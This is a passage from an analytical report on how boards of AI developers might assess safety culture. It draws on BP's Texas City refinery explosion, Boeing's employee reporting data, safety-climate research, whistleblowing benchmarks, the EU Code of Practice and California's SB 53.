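It is less clear how a board could improve a safety culture. A literature review for the NRC by PNNL, a government laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen their safety cultures, which suggests that even the nuclear industry has studied how to assess safety culture more thoroughly than how to improve it. The timetable would also need to change, because a nuclear plant runs the same reactor for decades, whereas an AI developer may release several models and hire hundreds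 of people between two assessments. Directors would need to see the evidence every quarter and order a new assessment after any large reorganisation instead of waiting two years.

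## BP Texas City: what a staff survey showed before the explosion

A staff survey at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, was a much clearer warning than the culture scores at US nuclear plants, which were only modestly related to how well the plants ran. Managers received the survey results in January 2005, and on 23 March an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

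### The "brutal facts"

Texas City was the third-largest refinery in the United States. BP had run it since merging with Amoco, its previous owner, in 1999. Three workers died there in 2004. After the last fatal accident, in September, the plant manager, Don Parus, commissioned a culture study because he wanted the "brutal facts" about staff attitudes, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*.

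The consultancy Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. Workers ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest. They blamed accidents mainly on understaffing and on pressure to produce and save time. They also described dangerous conditions that persisted after someone pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now".

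Telos reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and its consultants said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. Senior contractors pointed out specific hazards that they said other plants in the area did not have.

Telos's explanation was that managers were judged on injuries and budgets while they held the job, but the consequences of skipped maintenance might not appear until someone else had it. The refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could realistically expect to be gone by then.

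### Who heard the findings

The refinery's leaders accepted the report, and Parus told staff that he took responsibility for the results. In February 2005 they presented the main findings to two BP vice-presidents, one of them in charge of North American refining. BP's refining leadership had called for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and Parus had won back less than half of it. In the presentation, the refinery's leaders proposed restoring another $41 million, but not until the 2006 budget.

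On 17 March Parus summarised the report for the refinery's supervisors. He added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. BP's refining executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

The refinery's own safety plan, dated 15 March, also contained a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The Telos survey added evidence that this fear was widespread among the workforce and not limited to a few safety managers.

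The CSB traced the survey findings as far as the two vice-presidents. It also found that BP's regular safety reports to its top executives and directors did not mention the refinery's three major accidents in 2004. A director who relied on those reports would have had little reason to ask about Texas City.

Six days after Parus wrote to the supervisors, operators restarted a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while the tower overfilled, and a back-up alarm did not sound. The liquid escaped through a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and formed a vapour cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had put as close as 121 feet from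 the base of the stack.

Telos's findings fit the accident well, though they could not have shown which tower would overflow. Telos had warned that staff tended to tick boxes on safety forms and then forget about the risk, and on 23 March staff ticked off critical start-up steps without doing them. Managers knew before the restart that the level transmitter was faulty. BP kept the Telos report confidential until the day before Thanksgiving 2005, according to a blog post, *Two Internal BP Report Highly Critical of Company's Safety Practices* (2005).

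### Why a good injury rate reassured BP

Refineries have to manage both personal safety, which covers slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one person at a time, and process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. An injury rate mostly measures personal safety, because those accidents are far more common. A company can lower its injury rate by enforcing seat belt use and ladder safety, but these measures don't address process hazards such as corroded pipes.

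At Texas City, the reported injury rate improved while process safety worsened. In July 2004 the refinery told BP's head of refining and marketing that its injury rate was the "best ever". But between 2002 and 2004 the number of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%, and the refinery's process safety manager noted that the drop came after BP removed this measure from the bonus formula. BP still raised the site's bonuses for 2004, despite three deaths that year.

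BP had sensible reasons to pay attention to personal safety. In 2003, 70% of the deaths among its employees and contractors were related to driving, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion and which was led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. US law also required companies to report injuries, so they could easily compare themselves with their rivals. But BP wrongly treated a falling injury rate as proof that its refineries were unlikely to explode. The regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

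Injury counts may miss many injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of US workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment or losing a bonus. The Texas City safety plan listed fear of reporting incidents among the site's main risks.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on a monthly count of offensive answers or brief outages. The count would fall as engineers fixed common faults, and this would reassure the board. But the board would learn almost nothing from it about whether testers would notice that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

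### The Baker Panel's survey

The Baker Panel had 11 members, including a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and a union official who monitored refinery safety. It reviewed all five of BP's US refineries and used interviews, technical reviews and documents as well as a survey.

The panel could not find a suitable questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote one. Employees and contractors read 65 statements on subjects such as training, equipment and the reporting of near misses, and said how much they agreed with each. An outside research firm ran the survey at all five sites during the same two weeks of May 2006. Of the 10,298 eligible people, 7,451 (72%) took part.

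The table shows the percentage of people who disagreed with two favourable statements. The first was that management gave process safety a high priority through "actions and not just empty slogans". The second was that operational pressures did not lead to cutting corners on process safety.

| Refinery | Actions, not slogans: operators | Actions, not slogans: operations managers | No cut corners: operators | No cut corners: operations managers |
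|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 17% | 0% | 19% | 15% |
| Cherry Point | 12% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Texas City | 29% | 6% | 35% | 16% |
| Toledo | 54% | 12% | 49% | 14% |
| Whiting | 16% | 4% | 28% | 7% |

Operators were more critical than their managers at every refinery, as staff below executive level were at Australian banks. The gap was widest at Toledo. In the panel's interviews there, higher managers typically said that production did not override process safety, but hourly workers widely believed that it did.

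Toledo scored worse than Texas City, where the explosion had happened. The scores may still have been accurate, because the survey took place 14 months after the accident and the panel thought the culture at Texas City was improving. But the result should discourage a board from assuming that the next disaster will happen at the site with the lowest score.

The wording of a statement can also affect the answers. At Cherry Point, only 5% of maintenance workers disagreed that management backed its words with actions, but 41% agreed that process safety came second to production in their own work group. Agreeing with that second statement was the unfavourable answer, unlike with the two in the table. Contractors' answers were also much more negative on this statement at all five sites. Some people may have misread it or agreed out of habit, while others may trust the refinery's management more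 than their own supervisor. Directors should therefore check how a statement was worded before drawing conclusions from a single percentage.

The panel had no results from other companies and no earlier survey of BP to compare with, so it did not claim to know what a good score was. As a rough guide, it thought managers should look more closely when unfavourable answers approached 20%, and be particularly concerned above 25%. It published the questionnaire, but few companies seem to have used it. *The impact of the BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) reports answers from 384 subscribers to a process-safety mailing list, who knew the panel's report and thought it mattered beyond BP, but said that few organisations had run its survey.

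### What the panel found about the board

BP's directors had relied on information from management to monitor process safety. Staff combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, so the figures that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed the results of individual refineries. The board's ethics and environment committee received annual reports that discussed process-safety risks and what managers planned to do about them. Even so, the Baker Panel found "a substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they did. It concluded that the board had not ensured that management ran an effective process-safety system.

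The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said in a speech that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about process-safety risk (Claims Journal, 2007). If directors never got the information, the company should change what it sends them, but better reports won't help if directors got it and did nothing.

The CSB noted that no BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and called for BP to appoint one. The panel recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report to it every year for at least five years. Both recommendations are sensible, but the Telos report took little technical knowledge to understand. A retail executive on BP's board could have read that workers feared a catastrophe, seen the proposed 25% budget cut, and asked why BP was studying the danger while cutting the money to fix it.

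### Do poor scores come before accidents?

Texas City is a single case, and the Telos report is famous because the refinery blew up. Other companies may have had equally grim survey results and no disaster. Psychologists have looked for a general pattern using meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Most of these studies measure safety climate.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of workplace safety, covering workers from coal miners to hairstylists. They found that, of the factors they examined, a work group's shared view of safety had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. But most of the studies collected data on safety views and accidents at about the same time, often from the same people, so past accidents may have lowered the safety scores, as in the nuclear study.

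Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. A negative figure again means that better scores went with fewer injuries.

| What the studies compared | Pooled correlation | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| A group's safety climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| A group's injuries and its later safety climate | −0.29 | 10 |
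| Injuries and individuals' later views of safety | −0.16 | 32 |
| A group's view of management's commitment to safety and its later injuries | −0.30 | 10 |

Climate was thus at least as closely related to past injuries as to future ones. The difference between −0.24 and −0.29 is small, and an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for earlier ones. Beus and colleagues point out that Clarke had mixed individual and group results. Climate and injuries probably affect each other, so a board should expect scores to fall after a bad incident even if nothing else has changed.

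The scores predict injuries only weakly, since a correlation of −0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variation in injuries. The results also differed so much that climate may not predict injuries at all in some workplaces. Questions about management's commitment to safety gave the most consistent results. Predictions were weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period after the survey, so a fast-changing company has reason to repeat its survey more than once a year.

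A more recent meta-analysis of what produces a safety climate, *How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019), called climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes". It cited the two earlier meta-analyses for this, so it does not independently confirm their findings. "Robust" is fair if it means that studies repeatedly find the relationship, but it does not mean that the relationship is strong.

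A bigger problem for an AI developer is that these meta-analyses mostly count personal injuries, the same measure BP was wrong to rely on. Explosions are too rare to analyze this way. The nuclear study used plant performance instead, but its correlations were also modest. A good survey score is therefore not enough to justify approving a release.

### Four distortions and their remedies

The Baker Panel's survey had a high response rate, but 28% of the workforce still did not answer it. If 20% of those who replied to a question gave an unfavourable answer, the true figure for the whole workforce could be anywhere from 14% to 42%, depending on what the others thought. The panel raised participation by scheduling sessions where people could fill in a paper form and by showing a video featuring a union president, among others. A board should also ask for each team's response rate and send outside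 interviewers to any team with an unusually low one, since its members may have given up on surveys or be afraid of them.

Others answer, but cautiously, because they fear being identified. The panel promised not to produce results for any group of fewer than 15 people. This protected respondents but left gaps, such as the missing results for Toledo's maintenance managers. At an AI developer, the same rule could prevent separate results for the team that tests models for the most dangerous skills, which might have only a dozen members. The outside firm could combine that team with another that does similar work, or interview its members privately and report only the themes that several of them raised. Either way, the firm should keep the individual answers and never give them to the company.

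Managers may also coach their staff, usually without having to order anyone to lie. A manager can remind the team the day before that head office will see the scores, or that a bad result will mean months of extra meetings. The panel limited the opportunity for this by having outsiders introduce the survey, explain how it differed from BP's own and collect the answers. A board can do the same and add a question asking whether anyone suggested how to reply. It should also avoid tying managers' bonuses to survey scores, because that would give them a reason to influence the answers instead of fixing the problems.

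Finally, an average can hide one bad unit. Toledo supplied only about 7% of the responses to the panel's survey. If unfavourable answers there had risen by 30 percentage points, the figure for all five refineries would have risen by about two points, and few directors would have noticed. The effect would be stronger at an AI developer with 4,000 employees and 40 safety testers, where the company's score would fall by only one percentage point if every tester switched from a favourable to an unfavourable answer. Directors should therefore ask which teams scored lowest, and ask to see the testers' answers next to those of the managers who decide when to release a model.

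## Boeing: reading the reports that employees file

BP's workers described their fears because a consultancy asked, whereas speak-up data come from people who raise concerns unprompted, so a board can use them to spot problems between surveys. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to share these data with their directors every quarter. But the numbers are hard to interpret. At Boeing, for example, which has had a reporting portal and a board committee on safety since 2019, employees now file almost four times as many reports as they did in 2023.

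### Two crashes, a committee and a door plug

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that no board committee had been directly responsible for aircraft safety, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead.

By then the board had reorganised itself. *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, includes a timeline of the changes. In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, made safety experience a criterion for choosing directors, and had its pay committee consult the new committee about executives' safety performance. The company also launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees can confidentially report safety, quality or ethics concerns.

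On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing after repairs at Boeing's factory. Boeing's board had set up its safety committee more than four years before the accident.

### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered the expert review in 2020, and the panel began work in March 2023, ten months before the door plug failed. It did not investigate particular accidents. Hindsight is therefore less of a problem than it was for the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, although the panel admitted that quality problems that became public during its work had added to its concerns.

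The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys that the company and two unions had run. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with employees of Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from assembly workers to senior executives, but included only one director. Some of them mentioned the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees treated the interviews as an audit.

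The panel's February 2024 report described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation. Executives had produced manuals, training courses and a model of safety culture with five components, but many employees could not explain what the programme was for. Boeing counted how many people completed the training but did not measure what they had learned. In 2023 it also changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", dropping the promise to put safety first when it conflicts with the schedule.

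Part of this criticism is about vocabulary. A mechanic who has never heard of "Just Culture", one of the five components, may still stop work over a missing bolt. The findings about reporting are more serious because they concern what people did when they were worried about something.

Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees did not understand which to use. Many doubted that the Speak Up portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved the concerns managers heard. Employees who filed a report often never learned the outcome. A board committee that looked only at Speak Up figures would have missed most of the concerns, and could have concluded that there were few problems when employees simply distrusted the portal.

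Employees also had reason to fear retaliation. A manager who decided someone's pay and promotion might have to investigate that person's report. The panel was especially concerned about the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them away from the managers whose work they checked, but they could still be punished through salary decisions and furlough rankings. Some said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments.

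The panel also examined executives' pay. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. The directors who had set up a safety committee had also approved the bonus formula.

According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and the agency agreed with all 53.

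### Boeing's own figures

Employees filed more than six times as many Speak Up reports in January and February 2024 as in the same months of 2023. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) attributed the increase to its efforts to encourage reporting. But the door plug had blown off on 5 January, and AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether the figures showed a change in culture or a surge in concerns after the accident.

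Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the increase in employee reports at 220% for the whole of 2024, or 3.2 times the 2023 total. By 2025 the volume was nearly four times the 2023 level, which Boeing takes as a sign of growing trust. If employees filed reports at an even rate in 2023, these figures imply that reporting fell after February 2024 to about 2.6 times the 2023 level for the rest of the year, then rose again in 2025. Alarm about the door plug would explain the first peak but not the second rise.

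Changes other than greater trust could also explain the increase in reports. In 2024 Boeing trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report hazards, and made the portal easier to use. The panel had also asked it to record concerns that people raise informally with managers. If some of those concerns now go into Speak Up, the count would rise even if employees were no more willing to raise them than before. Boeing also published percentages without the number of reports, so outsiders cannot compare it with other companies.

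Some of the changes to the portal directly address the panel's concerns. Boeing no longer assigns a report to the direct manager of the employee who filed it, and the employee can follow its progress online.

The most useful figures come from a small survey. An outside firm, with FAA oversight, asks the employees who work on the FAA's behalf whether anyone has interfered with them in the past 12 months. The share who said yes fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. People can answer this question without filing a complaint, so the fall is better evidence of improvement than the rise in reports. But more than 50 people still said yes in 2024, and a third of those who received the survey did not reply.

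In May 2025 federal prosecutors agreed not to pursue a criminal case over the 737 MAX. Boeing promised to spend another $445 million on compliance, but the deal included no outside monitor, according to Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture*. Boeing (2026) reported that the FAA certified two long-awaited 737 models in 2026, and the company is raising production.

Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* states that the safety office now reports to the board's safety committee at every regular meeting and to the full board at least twice a year. However, the heads of the business units choose which risks to raise at the chief executive's safety reviews, so directors should ask the safety office what the business heads left out.

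In November 2026 Boeing's commercial division announced that it would cut 5% of its workforce. A day later Don Ruhmann, the company's safety chief, warned that relying only on dashboards and reports "is where you might get disconnected" from the factory floor, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). He added that employees must feel protected to keep coming forward. The job cuts will test whether they do, since the panel had identified furlough rankings as a possible means of retaliation. The board could ask whether people who had filed reports were more likely to lose their jobs than colleagues doing similar work.

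### More trouble or more trust?

The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and how likely they are to report each one. Suppose staff notice 40 problems and report a quarter of them, producing 10 reports. If the number rises to 32, staff may have noticed 128 problems and still reported a quarter, or noticed the same 40 and reported 80%. Directors would see a 220% increase in either case, although the first would mean the company is in serious trouble and the second that it has become much healthier.

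Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, came across this problem in a study of hospital teams, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected well-led teams to make fewer drug errors. Staff in eight hospital units answered a survey about leadership and teamwork, while medical investigators recorded drug errors over about six months by checking charts and relying on staff to mention mistakes.

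The recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units, and the better-led units had the higher rates. Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-led units were simply more willing to admit errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the units and judged how openly people talked about mistakes. The most open units had the most recorded errors, and nurses in the less open units expected to be blamed.

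The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had made, so some of the well-led units may actually have made more. But it gives directors good reason not to treat a low count as an achievement. A company can get zero reports by not telling employees that its reporting system exists. Yet Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who study internal reporting systems, wrote in an article for NAVEX, a company that sells such systems, that many executive teams had told them their goal was zero reports.

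Stubben and Welch tested the same idea on company data. According to Welch's account for NAVEX, the firm gave them access to anonymised hotline reports from roughly 5,000 public companies between 2004 and 2017. Another organisation supplied records of government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they concluded that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems.

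Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had fewer and smaller government fines, Internal Auditor reported. They also had fewer lawsuits. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% lower total settlements. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do. The association was stronger over three years.

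These differences are modest, and the reports may not have caused them. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance and weak internal controls used their systems less, so good management could explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. All the hotline data came from customers of one vendor, which benefits from the result. The reports also concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, so a board can learn little from them about rare technical disasters.

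They also found that fast-growing companies used their internal reporting systems less. Most frontier developers are growing fast, so their boards should be especially cautious about treating a low number of reports as reassuring.

### Six measures to ask for

A board can interpret report volume better alongside other measures. The benchmarks below for 2025 come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 4,052 of its customers. They are medians across organisations, except the share of retaliation claims upheld, which is calculated from all such claims combined.

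| Measure | How to calculate it | Benchmark | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports through all channels, divided by number of employees, times 100 | 1.65 | The company leaves out what managers hear |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports as a share of all reports | 55% | A low share may mean trust, or that only confident people report |
| Share upheld | Reports found wholly or partly correct, as a share of those with a clear finding | 44% | Investigators set difficult cases aside for lack of information |
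| Days to close | Median calendar days from receipt to closure | 28 | Staff refer a case to another department and mark it closed |
| Retaliation claims | Claims as a share of all reports, and the share upheld | 3.23%, of which 16% upheld | People who fear retaliation may not report it either |
| Reports that bypass line managers | Reports made outside the person's own chain of managers, as a share of all reports | None in NAVEX's data | Managers do not log what people tell them |

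NAVEX excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. This distorts the figures for small companies most, because a company with 200 employees needs at least five reports per 100 staff to be included. That probably helps explain why organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have a median of 3.27 reports per 100 staff, while larger ones are closer to 1. A board should therefore compare its company with others of similar size.

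When a board compares its company's reporting rate with those of other organisations, it should also check which channels they count. Organisations that recorded reports from every source had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 staff, against 1.06 for those that counted only hotline and web reports. A company could therefore double its rate by changing how it keeps records, even if staff reported no more often.

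Anonymous reports deserve a proper investigation, since companies upheld 34% of them, compared with 50% of reports from people who gave their names. The rate may be lower partly because investigators find it harder to question someone they can't identify. Safecall (2026), another provider, found that a similar share of reports, 56%, were anonymous. A board should worry more about a sudden rise in its own company's share of anonymous reports than about a share slightly above the benchmark, because a rise may mean that people have become afraid to give their names.

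The time taken to close cases can also mislead. The median rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, which could reflect overworked investigators or more thorough ones. Because the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, directors should ask for a list of every case open for more than 100 days.

Retaliation is the hardest of the six to measure. Companies upheld only 16% of retaliation claims, far below the rate for reports in general. Many claims may be mistaken, but it is also hard to prove why someone missed a promotion. At Boeing, the retaliation people described was mostly subtle in this way. Without waiting for a claim, a board can have someone independent check what has happened to each reporting employee's pay, performance rating and job six and twelve months after the report. If several have done worse than colleagues in similar roles, the directors should find out why.

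Reports that bypass line managers can be a good or a bad sign. People may use the hotline because they trust it, or because they have given up on their manager. When most people go to their managers, as at Boeing, the board needs to know that the managers pass the concerns on. These informal reports are valuable, since companies upheld 60% of those made through channels such as conversations and emails, compared with 39% of web reports and 33% of hotline calls.

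### A quiet quarter at a company of 3,000

Suppose an AI developer with 3,000 employees receives four reports in a quarter. At the overall benchmark of 1.65 per 100 staff, it would receive about 50 a year, or 12 a quarter. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, a quarter with four or fewer would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the directors would have good reason to be alarmed.

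But companies of this size receive closer to one report per 100 staff, which means 30 a year, or seven or eight a quarter. At that rate, about 13% of quarters would have four or fewer reports by chance alone, and 43% of years would have at least one such quarter. Quiet quarters are probably even more common than this, because one incident can prompt several reports at once, which spreads the year's reports less evenly. Whether four reports in a quarter looks alarming therefore depends on the benchmark.

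The other measures are even less informative at this scale. If one more of the four reports were anonymous, the anonymous share would rise by 25 percentage points. Retaliation claims make up 1.2% of reports in NAVEX's data and 3.23% at the median organisation, so this company would expect at most about one claim a year. If investigators upheld 16% of them, the board would see an upheld claim at most about once every six years. A year with no retaliation claims is therefore no evidence that nobody suffered retaliation.

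Small teams are even harder to monitor this way. If 40 of the employees test models for dangerous skills and report at the same rate as everyone else, together they will file one report every two and a half years. If they all refused to report, the board might not notice for years, so it needs interviews to learn whether the testers feel able to object.

A drop to four reports in a quarter, after two years of seven or eight, could be chance, but the directors should investigate if it followed a round of layoffs or the departure of someone who had complained. They can submit a test report to check that the channel works. They can also add two questions to the next anonymous survey, asking whether people saw a safety problem in the past three months and whether they reported it. If 60 people saw one and only four reported it, the count is low because people aren't reporting the problems they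 see.

The directors can also read all four reports in less than an hour. They can see what each person was worried about, who investigated, and whether the person got an answer. They can then check the reports against that quarter's exit interviews for anyone who described a safety problem but had never filed a report.

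## AI developers' written duties: the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to share employees' safety warnings with their directors, who should therefore not have to ask for them. Unlike SB 53, which does not mention culture, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes the first official description of a healthy risk culture at an AI developer.

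The Code describes safety culture broadly, but signing it is voluntary, and its signs of a healthy culture are only examples. SB 53 is binding, but its new whistleblower protections cover only some employees and a narrow range of concerns.

### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives these companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. Under Measure 8.3, a company promises to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The measure gives seven examples of indicators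 of a healthy risk culture.

The first is tone from the top, for instance leaders clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff. A company might be able to claim it has done this on the basis of an email from the chief executive. The Financial Stability Board's draft for banks was more demanding, because its test was whether leaders acted on the values they professed.

The company should also allow clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and let people challenge those decisions. Permission is easy to give, so a director would learn more by asking for the most recent decision that changed because somebody objected.

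The third indicator is that staff who assess risks should have enough incentive and independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased results. A board can check this by asking who decides a safety tester's bonus and promotion. If the head of product has a say, the tester is not very independent, whatever the organisation chart shows. Boeing's safety inspectors had a similar problem.

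Only the survey indicator depends on a measured result. Anonymous surveys should show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know which channels to use and understand the safety framework. But the Code sets no minimum score or response rate, and does not require companies to have an outside firm run the survey or to break down the results by team. The results could therefore be distorted in the ways the Baker Panel tried to prevent at BP, and even a well-run survey predicts accidents only weakly.

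Fifth, staff should actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company should act on reports appropriately. The Code treats use of a channel as a good sign, which fits the evidence from corporate hotlines better than the common goal of zero reports does. Judging whether the company responded appropriately is harder, and this is where Commonwealth Bank fell short.

The company should also tell workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and make the policy easy to find. This is only a compliance matter, and a director can check it quickly.

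Finally, the company should not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The Code's examples of retaliation include negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as well as dismissal, so they cover the subtle kind that Boeing's employees described. The protection covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, which seems to include contractors. But the indicator mentions only disclosures to authorities, not reports to a manager or a director.

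A signatory does not have to show all seven. The Code calls them "examples" and joins them with "and/or". Elsewhere, it uses "including" to introduce a required minimum. A signatory could therefore point to the chief executive's email and the annual whistleblowing notice and leave out the survey. The ECB had similar trouble turning a description of good culture into firm expectations for banks.

### What the Code offers a board

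Tone, challenge and incentives are also three of the Financial Stability Board's four indicators for banks. The Code covers the fourth, accountability, separately in Measure 8.1, which requires a company to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board to operational teams.

Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that they presume sufficient. A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create, and another executive, who must not run either, monitors those risks. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the system works, with outside help where appropriate.

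This gives directors two internal sources besides the executives who want to release the model. Both may still depend on the chief executive for their pay and budgets, so a board should ask to approve the appointment and dismissal of the head of audit.

Measure 8.2 of the EU Code is more concrete than the provisions on culture. It requires management bodies to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power may be the most revealing of these, because safety testers and product teams both need it and there may not be enough for both. Even a director who knows nothing about model testing can ask how much computing power the testers requested before the last release, how much they got and, if they got less, who made that decision.

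The Code also requires companies to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is failing. In the review, the company must list any cases in which it did not follow its framework and explain why. Directors should ask for the full list, since these cases are the contradictions that Schein advised looking for.

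### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and confirms that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI are among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the measure on culture. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

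Meta has not signed the Code but must still comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code itself states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers let it request information, demand access to models and recall them. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

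The power of the Commission's AI Office to request information probably matters most for risk culture. Signatories have to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show the office on request that they follow the Code. Officials could therefore ask what evidence a company relies on to judge that its culture is healthy. But they would struggle to prove a breach from a poor survey score, because the Code mentions the survey only as an example. Boards therefore can't rely on the AI Office to find out whether testers are afraid.

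### California's channel for warnings

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and covers large frontier developers. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Such a company must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report anonymously, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. It must also give anyone who reports a monthly update on the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. The company therefore needs a way to reply to someone it can't identify, such as a web portal with case numbers.

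Only "covered employees" have the right to use this channel. These are employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths caused by loss of control of a model. The definition would normally cover a safety tester but might not cover a product engineer who notices that the tests were cut short. A company can open its channel to everyone, however, and other employees keep their protection under California's general whistleblower law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments removed contractors from the new protections, so a developer need not offer the channel to outsiders it hires to attack its models before release.

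Covered employees can use it to report two kinds of concern. The first is that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Few testers with a nagging doubt could honestly say they had found a danger of that kind.

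The other kind of reportable concern is a violation of California's new AI transparency rules, which is a much easier standard to meet. The rules require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, according to AGORA's copy of the text. If a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that passes a certain score, a tester who sees such a model released without them can report it and doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the rule also gives companies a reason to promise less.

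SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who report a danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The ban applies only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" the information shows a danger or a violation, whereas the anonymous channel requires only good faith. An employee whose belief was sincere but unreasonable could therefore use the channel and then lack this protection if the company identified them. The list of recipients does not mention directors, so a tester who wrote to a non-executive director might have to argue that the director counted as a person with authority over them.

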